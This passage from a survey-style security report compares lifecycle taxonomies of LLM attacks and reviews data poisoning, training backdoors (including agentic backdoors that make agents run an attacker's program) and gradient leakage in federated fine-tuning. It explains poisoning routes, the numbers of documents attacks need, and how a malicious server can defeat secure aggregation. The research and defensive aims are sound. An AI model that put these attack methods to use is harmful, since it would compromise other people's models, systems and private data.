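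The same rule also gives stages that most lists lack. Optimisation is separate from training because a model can behave well until someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Updates are separate from the first release because they often install automatically, without review. Decommissioning is a stage because retired weights may still contain private data, and an attacker may be able to claim a retired model's name on a public site.

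The rule alone does not fix the number at 32, because almost any two activities expose somewhat different artefacts and the analyst must decide which differences are important. Batzolis and colleagues call the rule a guiding heuristic and accept that other boundaries are possible. They built the model from earlier literature rather than from measurements of attacks, and they leave the systematic mapping of known threats to its stages for later work. They also acknowledge that so much detail takes effort to apply, and suggest that organisations begin with the four layers alone.

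### Two stages and four capabilities

Batzolis and colleagues criticise the US government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for compressing everything before deployment into one training phase, which makes it impossible to distinguish annotation, alignment and distribution. The taxonomy does have only two stages, training and deployment, but it also classifies attacks by the type of AI system and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

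For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues name four attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, query access, and resource control, which covers documents and web pages that the model reads while it runs. These capabilities separate some attacks that other schemes separate by adding stages. For example, a hostile user and someone who writes a hostile web page both act during deployment, but the user has query access and the web page's writer has resource control.

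The text also describes the lifecycle in more detail than its two stages alone. It shows training as a pipeline of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and notes that poisoning can affect instruction tuning and human feedback as well as web data. It treats maliciously designed third-party models as a supply-chain problem.

The criticism still holds for one label, "training data control", which covers both a stranger whose web page ends up in a crawl and a paid annotator who ranks answers. A developer can vet the annotator, but can do little about the stranger except filter the data. The taxonomy describes both routes but gives them the same label, so a security team that relied on the labels alone would miss the difference.

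### Attacks that straddle stages

A backdoor is the best-known difficult case, because an attacker plants it during training but its trigger arrives at inference. Under the original definition, the attack is causative regardless of when the trigger appears, since the attacker has influenced training. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also place backdoors in the training phase.

Vassilev and colleagues give more weight to the trigger. Their taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and testing data. This requirement makes sense if the trigger is a strange pattern that nobody else would produce, but it is too strict for some LLM backdoors. Wang and colleagues describe a dishonest trainer who makes a model give misleading answers when a prompt contains certain words, such as the names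 of celebrities. Ordinary users will type those names themselves, so the attacker needs no access after training.

Classifying backdoors as training attacks can also mislead readers about where to defend against them. A company that buys a finished model may be unable to inspect its training data. But the company does control inference, and some of the backdoor defences that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list work at that stage by examining inputs.

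Their "demonstration-triggered" backdoors fit the training phase much less well. They depend on in-context learning, in which the model imitates a few worked examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The attacker tampers with these examples, known as demonstrations, but leaves the user's question and the training data untouched. The attack is in the training half of the catalogue because it is called a "backdoor".

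That placement fits poorly because the demonstrations affect the model only while they remain in the prompt. One could argue that they serve as a small training set, since the model picks up a pattern from them, but replacing them would remove the problem, while cleaning the original training data would achieve nothing. De Maio and colleagues cite a review of backdoors that separates training-time from inference-time threats, which is more useful here, though they too put all backdoors under training.

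Membership inference is hard to place for the opposite reason, because it concerns the training data but the attacker usually queries the finished model. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal therefore list it among attacks on trained models, and Vassilev and colleagues list it among attacks at deployment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead discuss it under pre-training, because that is when the model takes in the text. For a similar reason, De Maio and colleagues place the related problem of memorisation and data leakage in the training phase.

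Both placements are reasonable because the weakness arises during training, while the attacker acts at inference. Defences can also apply at either stage. A developer can train the model to depend less on any single record, or restrict what the finished service reveals. If a taxonomy lists the attack under only one stage, a reader may overlook the defences available at the other. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reduce this risk by recording the attacker's capability separately, in this case access to queries or to the model's confidence scores.

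Vassilev and colleagues describe "fine-tuning circumvention", in which an attacker removes a model's refusals by training it further, using either public weights or a fine-tuning service. A two-phase scheme could place this attack in either phase, because it involves training but happens after the developer has finished and released the model. For the developer, the attacker's control of the weights matters most, since no check on the original training data would prevent the attack.

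Attacks can still span several stages when a taxonomy has more of them. The 2024 serialisation attacks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, exploited the way software saves and loads model files. Batzolis and colleagues map these attacks to a run of stages from packaging to distribution. These finer labels describe the route more exactly than "training" or "deployment" would, but they don't place the attacks in a single stage. Batzolis and colleagues present this and two other incidents as illustrations of their model rather than proof that it works.

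### One poisoned document

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions from a collection of documents. An outsider adds a document that lists the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the assistant later retrieves it and repeats the details to an employee. The table shows how each scheme would classify this attack.

| Scheme | Where the document belongs | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|
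| Barreno and colleagues | Not causative, and only loosely exploratory | The attacker has not altered training |
| Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal | Attacks on trained models | The model's weights are intact |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Deployment, with resource control | The attacker can edit a source and need not be a user |
| Wang and colleagues | RAG, with a malicious contributor | Suspicion falls on people who supply documents |
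| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Retrieval and memory, with write access to the collection | Useful controls include approved sources, labels of origin and filtering at retrieval |
| Batzolis and colleagues | Document storage and retrieval, in the application layer | Particular components need examination |

The outsider's attack fits awkwardly into the oldest scheme because the outsider is neither changing the training set nor trying to discover anything about the model. In Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's scheme, the attack's phase is clear, but its name is less clear. The nearest entry is adversarial input, although that mainly describes attackers who write the prompt themselves. A document that contains only a false fact doesn't tamper with a training set, as data poisoning does, or add instructions, as prompt injection does. If the document also contained a hidden command, the attack would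 clearly be indirect prompt injection.

If the company fine-tunes its model on the same collection before anyone notices the document, the false details may end up in the weights as well. Deleting the document would stop the assistant from retrieving it, but might not stop the model from repeating what it learned. The company may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. In the two-phase scheme, the attack now counts as data poisoning rather than an attack on a trained model. This distinction is coarse, but the company can use it to judge how difficult the recovery will be.

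The finer schemes show how the document could get from the RAG collection into the training data. If the model were fine-tuned on the collection, Wang and colleagues would look at contributors to fine-tuning instead of contributors to RAG, though the same person may be both. Batzolis and colleagues describe a feedback loop from the application layer back to the data layer. Even without deliberate fine-tuning on the collection, a wrong answer that an employee marked as helpful could enter the next round of training data. This route is easy to miss because they give the loop no stage of its own and split it between feedback collection, data sourcing, and the operational work that connects them.

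For this document, the eight-stage scheme is the most useful to someone who has to choose defences, because it identifies the attacker's access and links each stage to specific controls. The 32-stage model separates storage, retrieval, input checking, output filtering and permission control, which could help a large organisation decide who is responsible for each. But Batzolis and colleagues give detailed threats mainly for the thirteen stages they add, which don't include document storage or retrieval. Two stages are enough to ask whether the model itself has changed. Beyond that, recording what the attacker can reach seems to help more than adding stages, which is why the scheme by Vassilev and colleagues is so useful with only two.

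### Where governance evidence gathers

A detailed lifecycle can also show which stages the rules on AI apply to. Batzolis and colleagues mapped provisions from these sources onto their layers: the EU AI Act, which is law; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which organisations can seek certification. They divided the provisions into "decision-shaping" ones, which affect choices such as what data to collect or how to align a model, and "evidence-producing" ones, which require records such as documents, logs and reports.

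In the mapping, Batzolis and colleagues count 33 provisions that belong to particular parts of the lifecycle. Ten of the eleven in the data and model layers shape decisions, and all 22 from the boundary between the model and distribution layers onwards produce evidence. They conclude that most evidence is produced near deployment, where regulators can see the system, while developers make the most consequential decisions earlier and with less scrutiny.

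A company could complete all the later paperwork for a model that somebody had already poisoned, because the weights would contain the fault before most of the evidence existed. Batzolis and colleagues point to the stage when a data team hands its records to the team that trains the model. No outside body checks that the records are complete, and later testing cannot fully make up for what is missing. The company that deploys the model usually knows little about these early choices, though it has to answer for how the system behaves.

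The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Batzolis and colleagues write that the EU Act's rules for general-purpose models are evidence-producing, yet two of those rules, on summarising training data and on adversarial testing, are among the eleven early provisions. A consistent count would therefore classify at most nine of the eleven as decision-shaping. They also count human oversight as evidence-producing, which is debatable because requiring that people be able to oversee a system affects its design as well as its records.

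Batzolis and colleagues go too far in saying that enforcement is absent from the early layers. Their table places the Act's article on data governance there, and it is a legal requirement like the later ones. It would be more defensible to say that outsiders find it harder to check compliance in those layers. They admit that the mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, but they expect the overall imbalance to remain.

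## What can an attacker do through the training data?

Data poisoning can distort a model's answers for everyone, or plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal write a backdoor attack as an addition to a clean dataset $D$:

$$D_{\text{backdoor}} = D \cup D^*, \qquad D^* = \{(x^*, y^*)\}$$

Each added example pairs an input containing the trigger, $x^*$, with the output that the attacker wants, $y^*$. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is its continuation. Training on the combined set produces a model $F^*$ that behaves in two ways:

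$$F^*(x) = y, \qquad F^*(x^*) = y^*$$

The model gives the expected output $y$ on an ordinary input $x$ and the attacker's output on a triggered input. The attacker needs the normal behaviour as much as the triggered behaviour, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs will then find nothing wrong.

Their notation for poisoning is looser. They write $D_{\text{poisoned}} = D^*$, where $D^*$ now means an altered copy of the whole dataset instead of a set of extra examples. Attackers want the model to make mistakes they can exploit, often without a visible drop in overall accuracy. This definition allows a trigger but doesn't require one, so it also covers backdoors planted through data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore treat backdoors as a special case of poisoning.

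Poisoning is better thought of as a method and a backdoor as a result, since each can occur without the other. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* uses a separate term, "safety alignment drift", for fine-tuning that changes a model's refusals in general. It also defines a trigger broadly, as any pattern in the input, because researchers have moved on from single words to topics, long templates and cues in another language. A filter that looks for odd strings would not detect a topic used as a trigger.

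### Routes into the data

Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between indexing and downloading. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content later. If an attacker has meanwhile bought an expired domain on the list, the developer trains on material that the dataset's curators never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that such an attack could poison 0.01% (about 40,000 items) of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60.

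Front-running poisoning targets sources such as Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at regular intervals. The attacker makes an edit shortly before the copy, so it can still enter the dataset even if the site's editors later remove it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. Together, these figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. The 4% counts tokens and the 0.067% counts documents, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that 0.27% is too high for newer collections.

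Graf and colleagues looked at a less selective route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment on a random page ends up in a training set:

$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first factor is the share of sampled pages with comments. The second is the share of inserted comments that survived conversion to plain text, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality. At the resulting rate, an attacker would need nearly 200,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

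However, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages rather than posting on live sites, and a site's protection against bots may not be visible in a saved copy. They also tested only the filters used for Dolma 3. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because their content does not appear in the captured text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

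Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people. An attacker might contribute instructions through a crowdsourcing project, or be a user whose conversations the developer later reuses. Souly and colleagues add that outside contractors could include an infiltrator, though they say researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the web. An annotator who prefers bad answers can also corrupt the reward model through the preference data.

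In the last route, the attacker uploads a backdoored model for others to download and never touches the victim's data. Attackers can do the same with adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. Das and colleagues describe an attack called BadGPT, in which victims download a model that the attacker has already corrupted through reinforcement learning, so they would find nothing wrong even if they checked every example in their own training data.

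### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to express the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. One study cited by Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage must poison more documents as models grow, and the danger would seem to shrink.

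Souly and colleagues, a team led from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of every set-up and some extra runs on different amounts of clean text.

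The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training text:

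| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The last column assumes the same average document length as in the experiment. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, a number of documents that was barely enough for the smallest model should have been too few for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

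Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution. To test this, the team trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The models learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, so extra clean text seems to offer little protection even at a fixed model size.

The team tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 documents had a weaker effect on the smallest model, increasing perplexity by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the others. At 500 documents the differences largely disappeared.

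A second attack trained a model to switch from English to German. The team continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because fewer separate updates then included poisoned text.

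The percentage still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this kind of damage as

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data and each $P$ is a model's perplexity on clean text. This doesn't contradict the constant-number result, because a successful backdoor leaves performance on clean text nearly unchanged. But it does mean that *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* goes too far in stating, without qualification, that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of samples and not on their rate.

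### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a plainly harmful behaviour, though only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it again made little difference. They summarised the results in a formula for the attack success rate (ASR):

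$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could also fit the results, so this one is best read as a description of these runs.

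GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the language-switching behaviour, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The training settings mattered more than the dataset's size. In the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

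The order of the examples also matters. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones. An attacker who contributes to a dataset usually can't control its order, but developers normally shuffle their data, which helps the attack.

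A model can also stop refusing harmful requests without an attacker's involvement. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training of a model that already follows instructions. A customer whose fine-tuned model has become more compliant therefore cannot conclude that somebody poisoned the data.

### Surviving later training

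Souly and colleagues could not easily test harmful compliance during pre-training, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse and so has no refusals for a trigger to switch off. The two behaviours they tested at that stage were gibberish and a change of language. Anthropic calls these "low-stakes" and adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to send out private data.

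The study did not put its models through realistic post-training either, but it ran a small simulation by training backdoored models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, whereas a real developer might not know what to train against.

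Earlier research was mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors from pre-training survived later fine-tuning but most jailbreaking backdoors did not. In another, backdoors persisted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pre-training.

The most direct evidence on harmful behaviour comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1%, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They used only clean data for the later training, which consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. The poison was designed to make the agents download and run the attacker's program on the user's computer. In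 the more successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could already be present on that computer.

| Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 tries works. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rate per try, about one in two, is more useful for judging a single encounter and is still alarming. Results varied widely between repeats, from 24% to 84% over 32 tries for the middle model. When the attacker instead had to place a rare string where the agent would read it, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5% over 32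 tries and 1.8% per try. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned models.

These results show that a dangerous backdoor can survive a full course of clean training, but they don't replicate the constant-number finding. A poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. The main experiments all used the same amount of text, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string on one 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts over 32 tries, compared with 20% for a matching model at the full rate.

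Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish study produced only a faint effect, which is good reason not to assume that 250 are enough for backdoors in general. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered, since a different style at the same 0.1% reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor, without using a trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Ordinary training may correct an opinion that shows up in everyday answers more easily than a behaviour that stays dormant, but the two studies differ in too many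 other ways to confirm this.

At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the shift before tuning grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as much poison. This fits the view that the amount of poison matters more than its percentage of the training data, although model size changed too.

### What carries over from small classifiers

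Much of the backdoor research in the survey by Das and colleagues is older than these experiments and concerns simpler systems. Of the seven backdoor methods in their table, they describe four as limited to simple tasks such as text classification and note that a fifth was never tested on LLMs. A sixth, BadAgent, attacks agents, but only small ones. The seventh, BadChain, targets reasoning and requires no access to the training data, though they list it in their text among the methods for simple tasks.

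Das and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that backdoors which work on older models may fail on LLMs and that nobody had tested several of the methods on models the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. An attacker only has to make a classifier choose one wrong label from a short list, whereas a backdoor in a general-purpose model has to work across countless wordings of the same task without disturbing the model's other behaviour. Das and colleagues cite research that found language models much harder to backdoor for this reason, although that research also measured success on text classification.

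The basic mechanism also works on models that generate text. Studies by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues show that such a model can learn to produce an unwanted output in response to a trigger and still pass ordinary tests. The older work on code completion is also relevant because the attackers placed poisoned files in public repositories, which developers still use as training data.

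Attack success rates measured on one model may not hold for another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* retested published attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit a model's weights worked on earlier models but were less effective on recent open ones. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success in larger models for backdoors that carry over from one language to another, but these backdoors failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

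## What can shared gradients reveal about private text?

Gradient leakage extracts private text from the updates that machines or organisations exchange while training a model together, unlike poisoning, which alters the model itself.

### Why machines exchange gradients

Training a large model on one processor would take far too long, so developers split the work across many machines. Each machine computes a gradient from its own portion of the text, and the machines combine their gradients so that they all adjust the model in the same way. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes two arrangements. In one, every machine sends its gradient to a central parameter server, so whoever controls the server could spy on all of them. In the other, neighbouring machines exchange gradients without a server, so any participant could spy on its neighbours.

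Federated learning uses the same exchange, but to train on data that its owners cannot share. For example, several hospitals may want a model that has learned from all their patients, but they cannot share the records. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the resulting update to a coordinating server, which averages the updates and returns an improved model. For a long time, people assumed this was safe because the records never left the hospitals.

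Shared gradients can reveal private text because a gradient specifies changes to the model's weights, and those changes depend on the text that produced it. The embedding layer, for example, stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and only the tokens in the training text produce a gradient there. Anyone who sees that part of the gradient can tell which tokens the text contained, but not their order.

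### Matching a gradient

To recover the text itself, an attacker can look for an input that would have produced the same gradient. The objective that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give can be written in two steps:

$$g = \nabla L(F(x), y), \qquad g' = \nabla L(F(x'), y')$$

$$x^*, y^* = \arg\min_{x', y'} \left\| g' - g \right\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the model, $L$ is the loss, which measures its error, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker has seen $g$, the gradient for the private text $x$ and its correct answer $y$, such as a label. The attacker computes $g'$ from a dummy text $x'$ and answer $y'$, which start out random. The double bars denote the distance between the two gradients, and $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the reconstruction that makes this distance smallest. The minimum here is over $x'$ and $y'$, as in the original version by Zhu and colleagues.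 Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal print $x$ and $y$ under "arg min", which appears to be a slip, since the attacker cannot adjust the private text.

Attacks that gradually improve a guess in this way are called optimisation-based. Analytic attacks work out the input more directly from the algebraic structure of the gradient, and Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe them as faster and more accurate. The two also classify attackers by the resources available to them. An auxiliary-free attacker has only the model's parameters and the gradients, while an auxiliary-based attacker also has resources such as a similar dataset or a generative model.

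Whether the server is "honest-but-curious" or malicious matters at least as much when reading the results. An honest-but-curious server runs the training correctly, and its operator only studies the updates it receives. A malicious server sends out a model that its operator has altered to make the updates more revealing.

### From three passages to whole batches

In the first demonstration on text, Zhu and colleagues attacked a version of BERT, an early Google language model, that had random weights. They showed only three short passages, taken from a conference website and recovered almost intact, and gave no recovery score for text. Their stated limit of eight examples per batch, the group of examples used to compute one gradient, came from experiments on images.

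Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, tested their attack on standard sets of sentences. Their abstract reports that it recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens, which matches their example of a sentence with eight of its nine tokens recovered. The averages were much lower, from 29% on a small version of BERT to 50% on the largest. On one model, the attack recovered 34% of the tokens in sentences of about ten words, but 23% in texts of about 50 words.

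*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) added an auxiliary language model, GPT-2, to steer the search towards natural word orders. Results were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words or tokens match the original, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for adjacent pairs. For sentences of five to nine words, the scores were 89.6 and 51.9 out of 100, so the attack recovered most of the words but only about half of the pairs. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite TAG and LAMP as evidence that attackers can reconstruct private data "with high accuracy", which is fair for LAMP on very short sentences but not for TAG's averages.

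*DAGER* (2024) reports a much larger improvement, using no auxiliary data and assuming only an honest-but-curious server. Earlier attacks struggled because words are discrete, so a slightly wrong token is a different word, whereas a picture with a slightly wrong pixel is still recognisable. DAGER exploits this discreteness. Because the vocabulary is finite, the attacker can test which tokens are consistent with the gradient instead of adjusting a guess.

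The test works while the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's embedding dimension, the number of values that represent each token. That dimension is 768 for the GPT-2 model in the experiments and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Beyond that limit, the gradient no longer separates the right tokens from the wrong ones.

| Source | Model | Texts per batch | Text length | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
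|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | BERT, base size | 1 | about 5 to 100 words | 42.0 | 7.8 |
| Balunović and colleagues | BERT, base size | 1 | 5 to 9 words | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| Balunović and colleagues | BERT, base size | 4 | 14 to 27 words | 35.1 | 4.2 |
| *DAGER* | BERT, base size | 8 | 14 to 27 words | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 16 | 14 to 27 words | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 128 | 14 to 27 words | 0.0 | 0.0 |
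| *DAGER* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 128 | 14 to 27 words | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The result on BERT is weak for a separate reason, which is that BERT processes text in both directions at once, so the attacker has to search through whole combinations of tokens. With GPT-2 and Llama 2, which process text from left to right, the attacker can rebuild a text one token at a time.

The batch of 128 contained relatively little text because each item was a single sentence from a film review. DAGER also recovered one 512-token legal text perfectly from GPT-2, while LAMP scored 10.1. Eight texts of that length would contain 4,096 tokens, which reaches the limit for Llama 2. Larger models may leak more per update because their embedding dimension is larger, but a batch of long documents can still exceed the limit.

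### Newer models and smaller updates

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack for long texts and large batches, where DAGER becomes slow and unstable. Li and Li tested it on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, with texts of up to 512 tokens. It clearly outperformed earlier attacks on long texts in batches of 16 and still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128, but it does not guarantee an exact result.

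In the examples, DAGER sometimes merged two texts from the same batch into one fluent passage when they began alike. With medical notes, this error could attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient, and the attacker would have no obvious way to notice.

Many organisations now fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices added to them. Participants in federated learning then share gradients for those matrices only, so less information leaves each site. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of image models, explains that such a gradient may no longer identify a unique input, because several inputs could have produced it.

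The protection this gives depends partly on the rank, which sets the size of the matrices. DAGER scored 94 to 95 on Llama 2 at rank 256, a rank its paper calls standard for that model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) puts the typical range at 1 to 64 and points out that DAGER works only when a batch has no more tokens than the rank. At rank 16, this would limit the batch to a single short sentence.

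Sami and colleagues got around the limit by assuming a malicious server that supplies an altered base model and altered LoRA matrices. At rank 4, they recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from most of the models they tested. With 64 texts in a batch, they still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. Their language models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small and old by current standards. De Maio and colleagues cite another attack, ReCIT, as evidence that small updates can be enough for near-complete recovery.

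The MineGrad attack is not designed to keep the model useful. Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice, since federated training often runs in the background, for instance while a phone charges overnight. This argument is less convincing for a hospital whose staff check the results of each round. But the attack needs only one round, so the server's operator may have the text before anyone investigates.

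An attack's failure is weak evidence that sharing gradients is safe. Zhu and colleagues found that zeroing more than about 20% of the gradient's values, smallest first, defeated their attack on images. The same measure did not protect against MineGrad, even at 99%. Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, did stop MineGrad, though Sami and colleagues did not try to adapt the attack to it. *TIGER* (2026) points out that some earlier attacks on text fail after small numerical disturbances, so researchers may underestimate what a sturdier method could recover.

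### Batches, local updates and secure aggregation

A larger batch generally makes reconstruction harder because the attacker sees only the average of the gradients from all its texts. In experiments by Balunović and colleagues, increasing the batch from one short sentence to four reduced the best ROUGE-1 score from 89.6 to 66.2. DAGER's accuracy depends more on the total number of tokens than on the number of texts, and it stays almost perfect until that total gets close to the embedding dimension. Adding a few more short texts to each batch may therefore give no extra protection against DAGER.

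Federated systems often let each party make several updates locally before sending anything. This saves communication, but it did little to hide individual texts in the published tests. Balunović and colleagues found that four local steps, each on one sentence, leaked about as much as a single step on a batch of four. DAGER still scored 95.4 on GPT-2 after ten passes over the same 16 reviews. A higher learning rate reduced the score to 84.2.

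Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which each party masks its update so that the server can read only the combined total. Against an honest-but-curious server, it should have the same effect as a much larger batch. If 50 banks each contribute 500 tokens, the total covers 25,000 tokens, far beyond DAGER's limit for Llama 2. With only two or three participants and short texts, the total could still cover few enough tokens to attack.

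A malicious server can undermine the protocol without breaking its cryptography, because the protocol hides what the parties send but does not check what the server sends them. Sami and colleagues simulated a server that sends its target a different model from everyone else's, so that the other parties' updates add nothing to the part of the total that the attacker wants. The attack recovered, on average, every token of 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. Increasing the number of users from 25 to 100 made no difference. Participants would therefore also need to confirm that they had all received the same model, though this would not reveal tampering that affected everyone equally.

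### Who could see the gradients?

When one company trains a model in its own data centre, gradient leakage adds little to the risk, because an employee or intruder who could capture the gradients could often copy the training data directly. Pre-training batches also commonly contain millions of tokens, which makes individual texts harder to recover, although each machine handles only a share of them. The attack matters more if the company rents its machines, or if an intruder can read the network traffic but not the stored data.

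Federated fine-tuning by hospitals or banks is different because the people who receive the updates are not supposed to see the data. The server's operator, which might be a technology supplier or one of the participating banks, receives a new update from every participant in each round. It also already has the model's weights, which an outsider would have to steal. In a system without a server, the other participants are in a similar position. Fine-tuning batches also tend to be much smaller than pre-training batches.

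The experiments mostly used public material such as film reviews and news, so they do not directly measure the risk to clinical letters. Clinical letters are longer than most of these texts, which makes exact recovery harder. But an attacker may not need the whole letter, because a name and a diagnosis could be enough to harm the patient.

Like Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, De Maio and colleagues put the attack in their training phase. But they refer in their introduction to "gradient leakage in fine-tuning processes", and in their worked scenario several clients fine-tune a shared model on medical or legal documents. Fine-tuning is the more useful label for a defender, because separate organisations are most likely to exchange updates at that stage.

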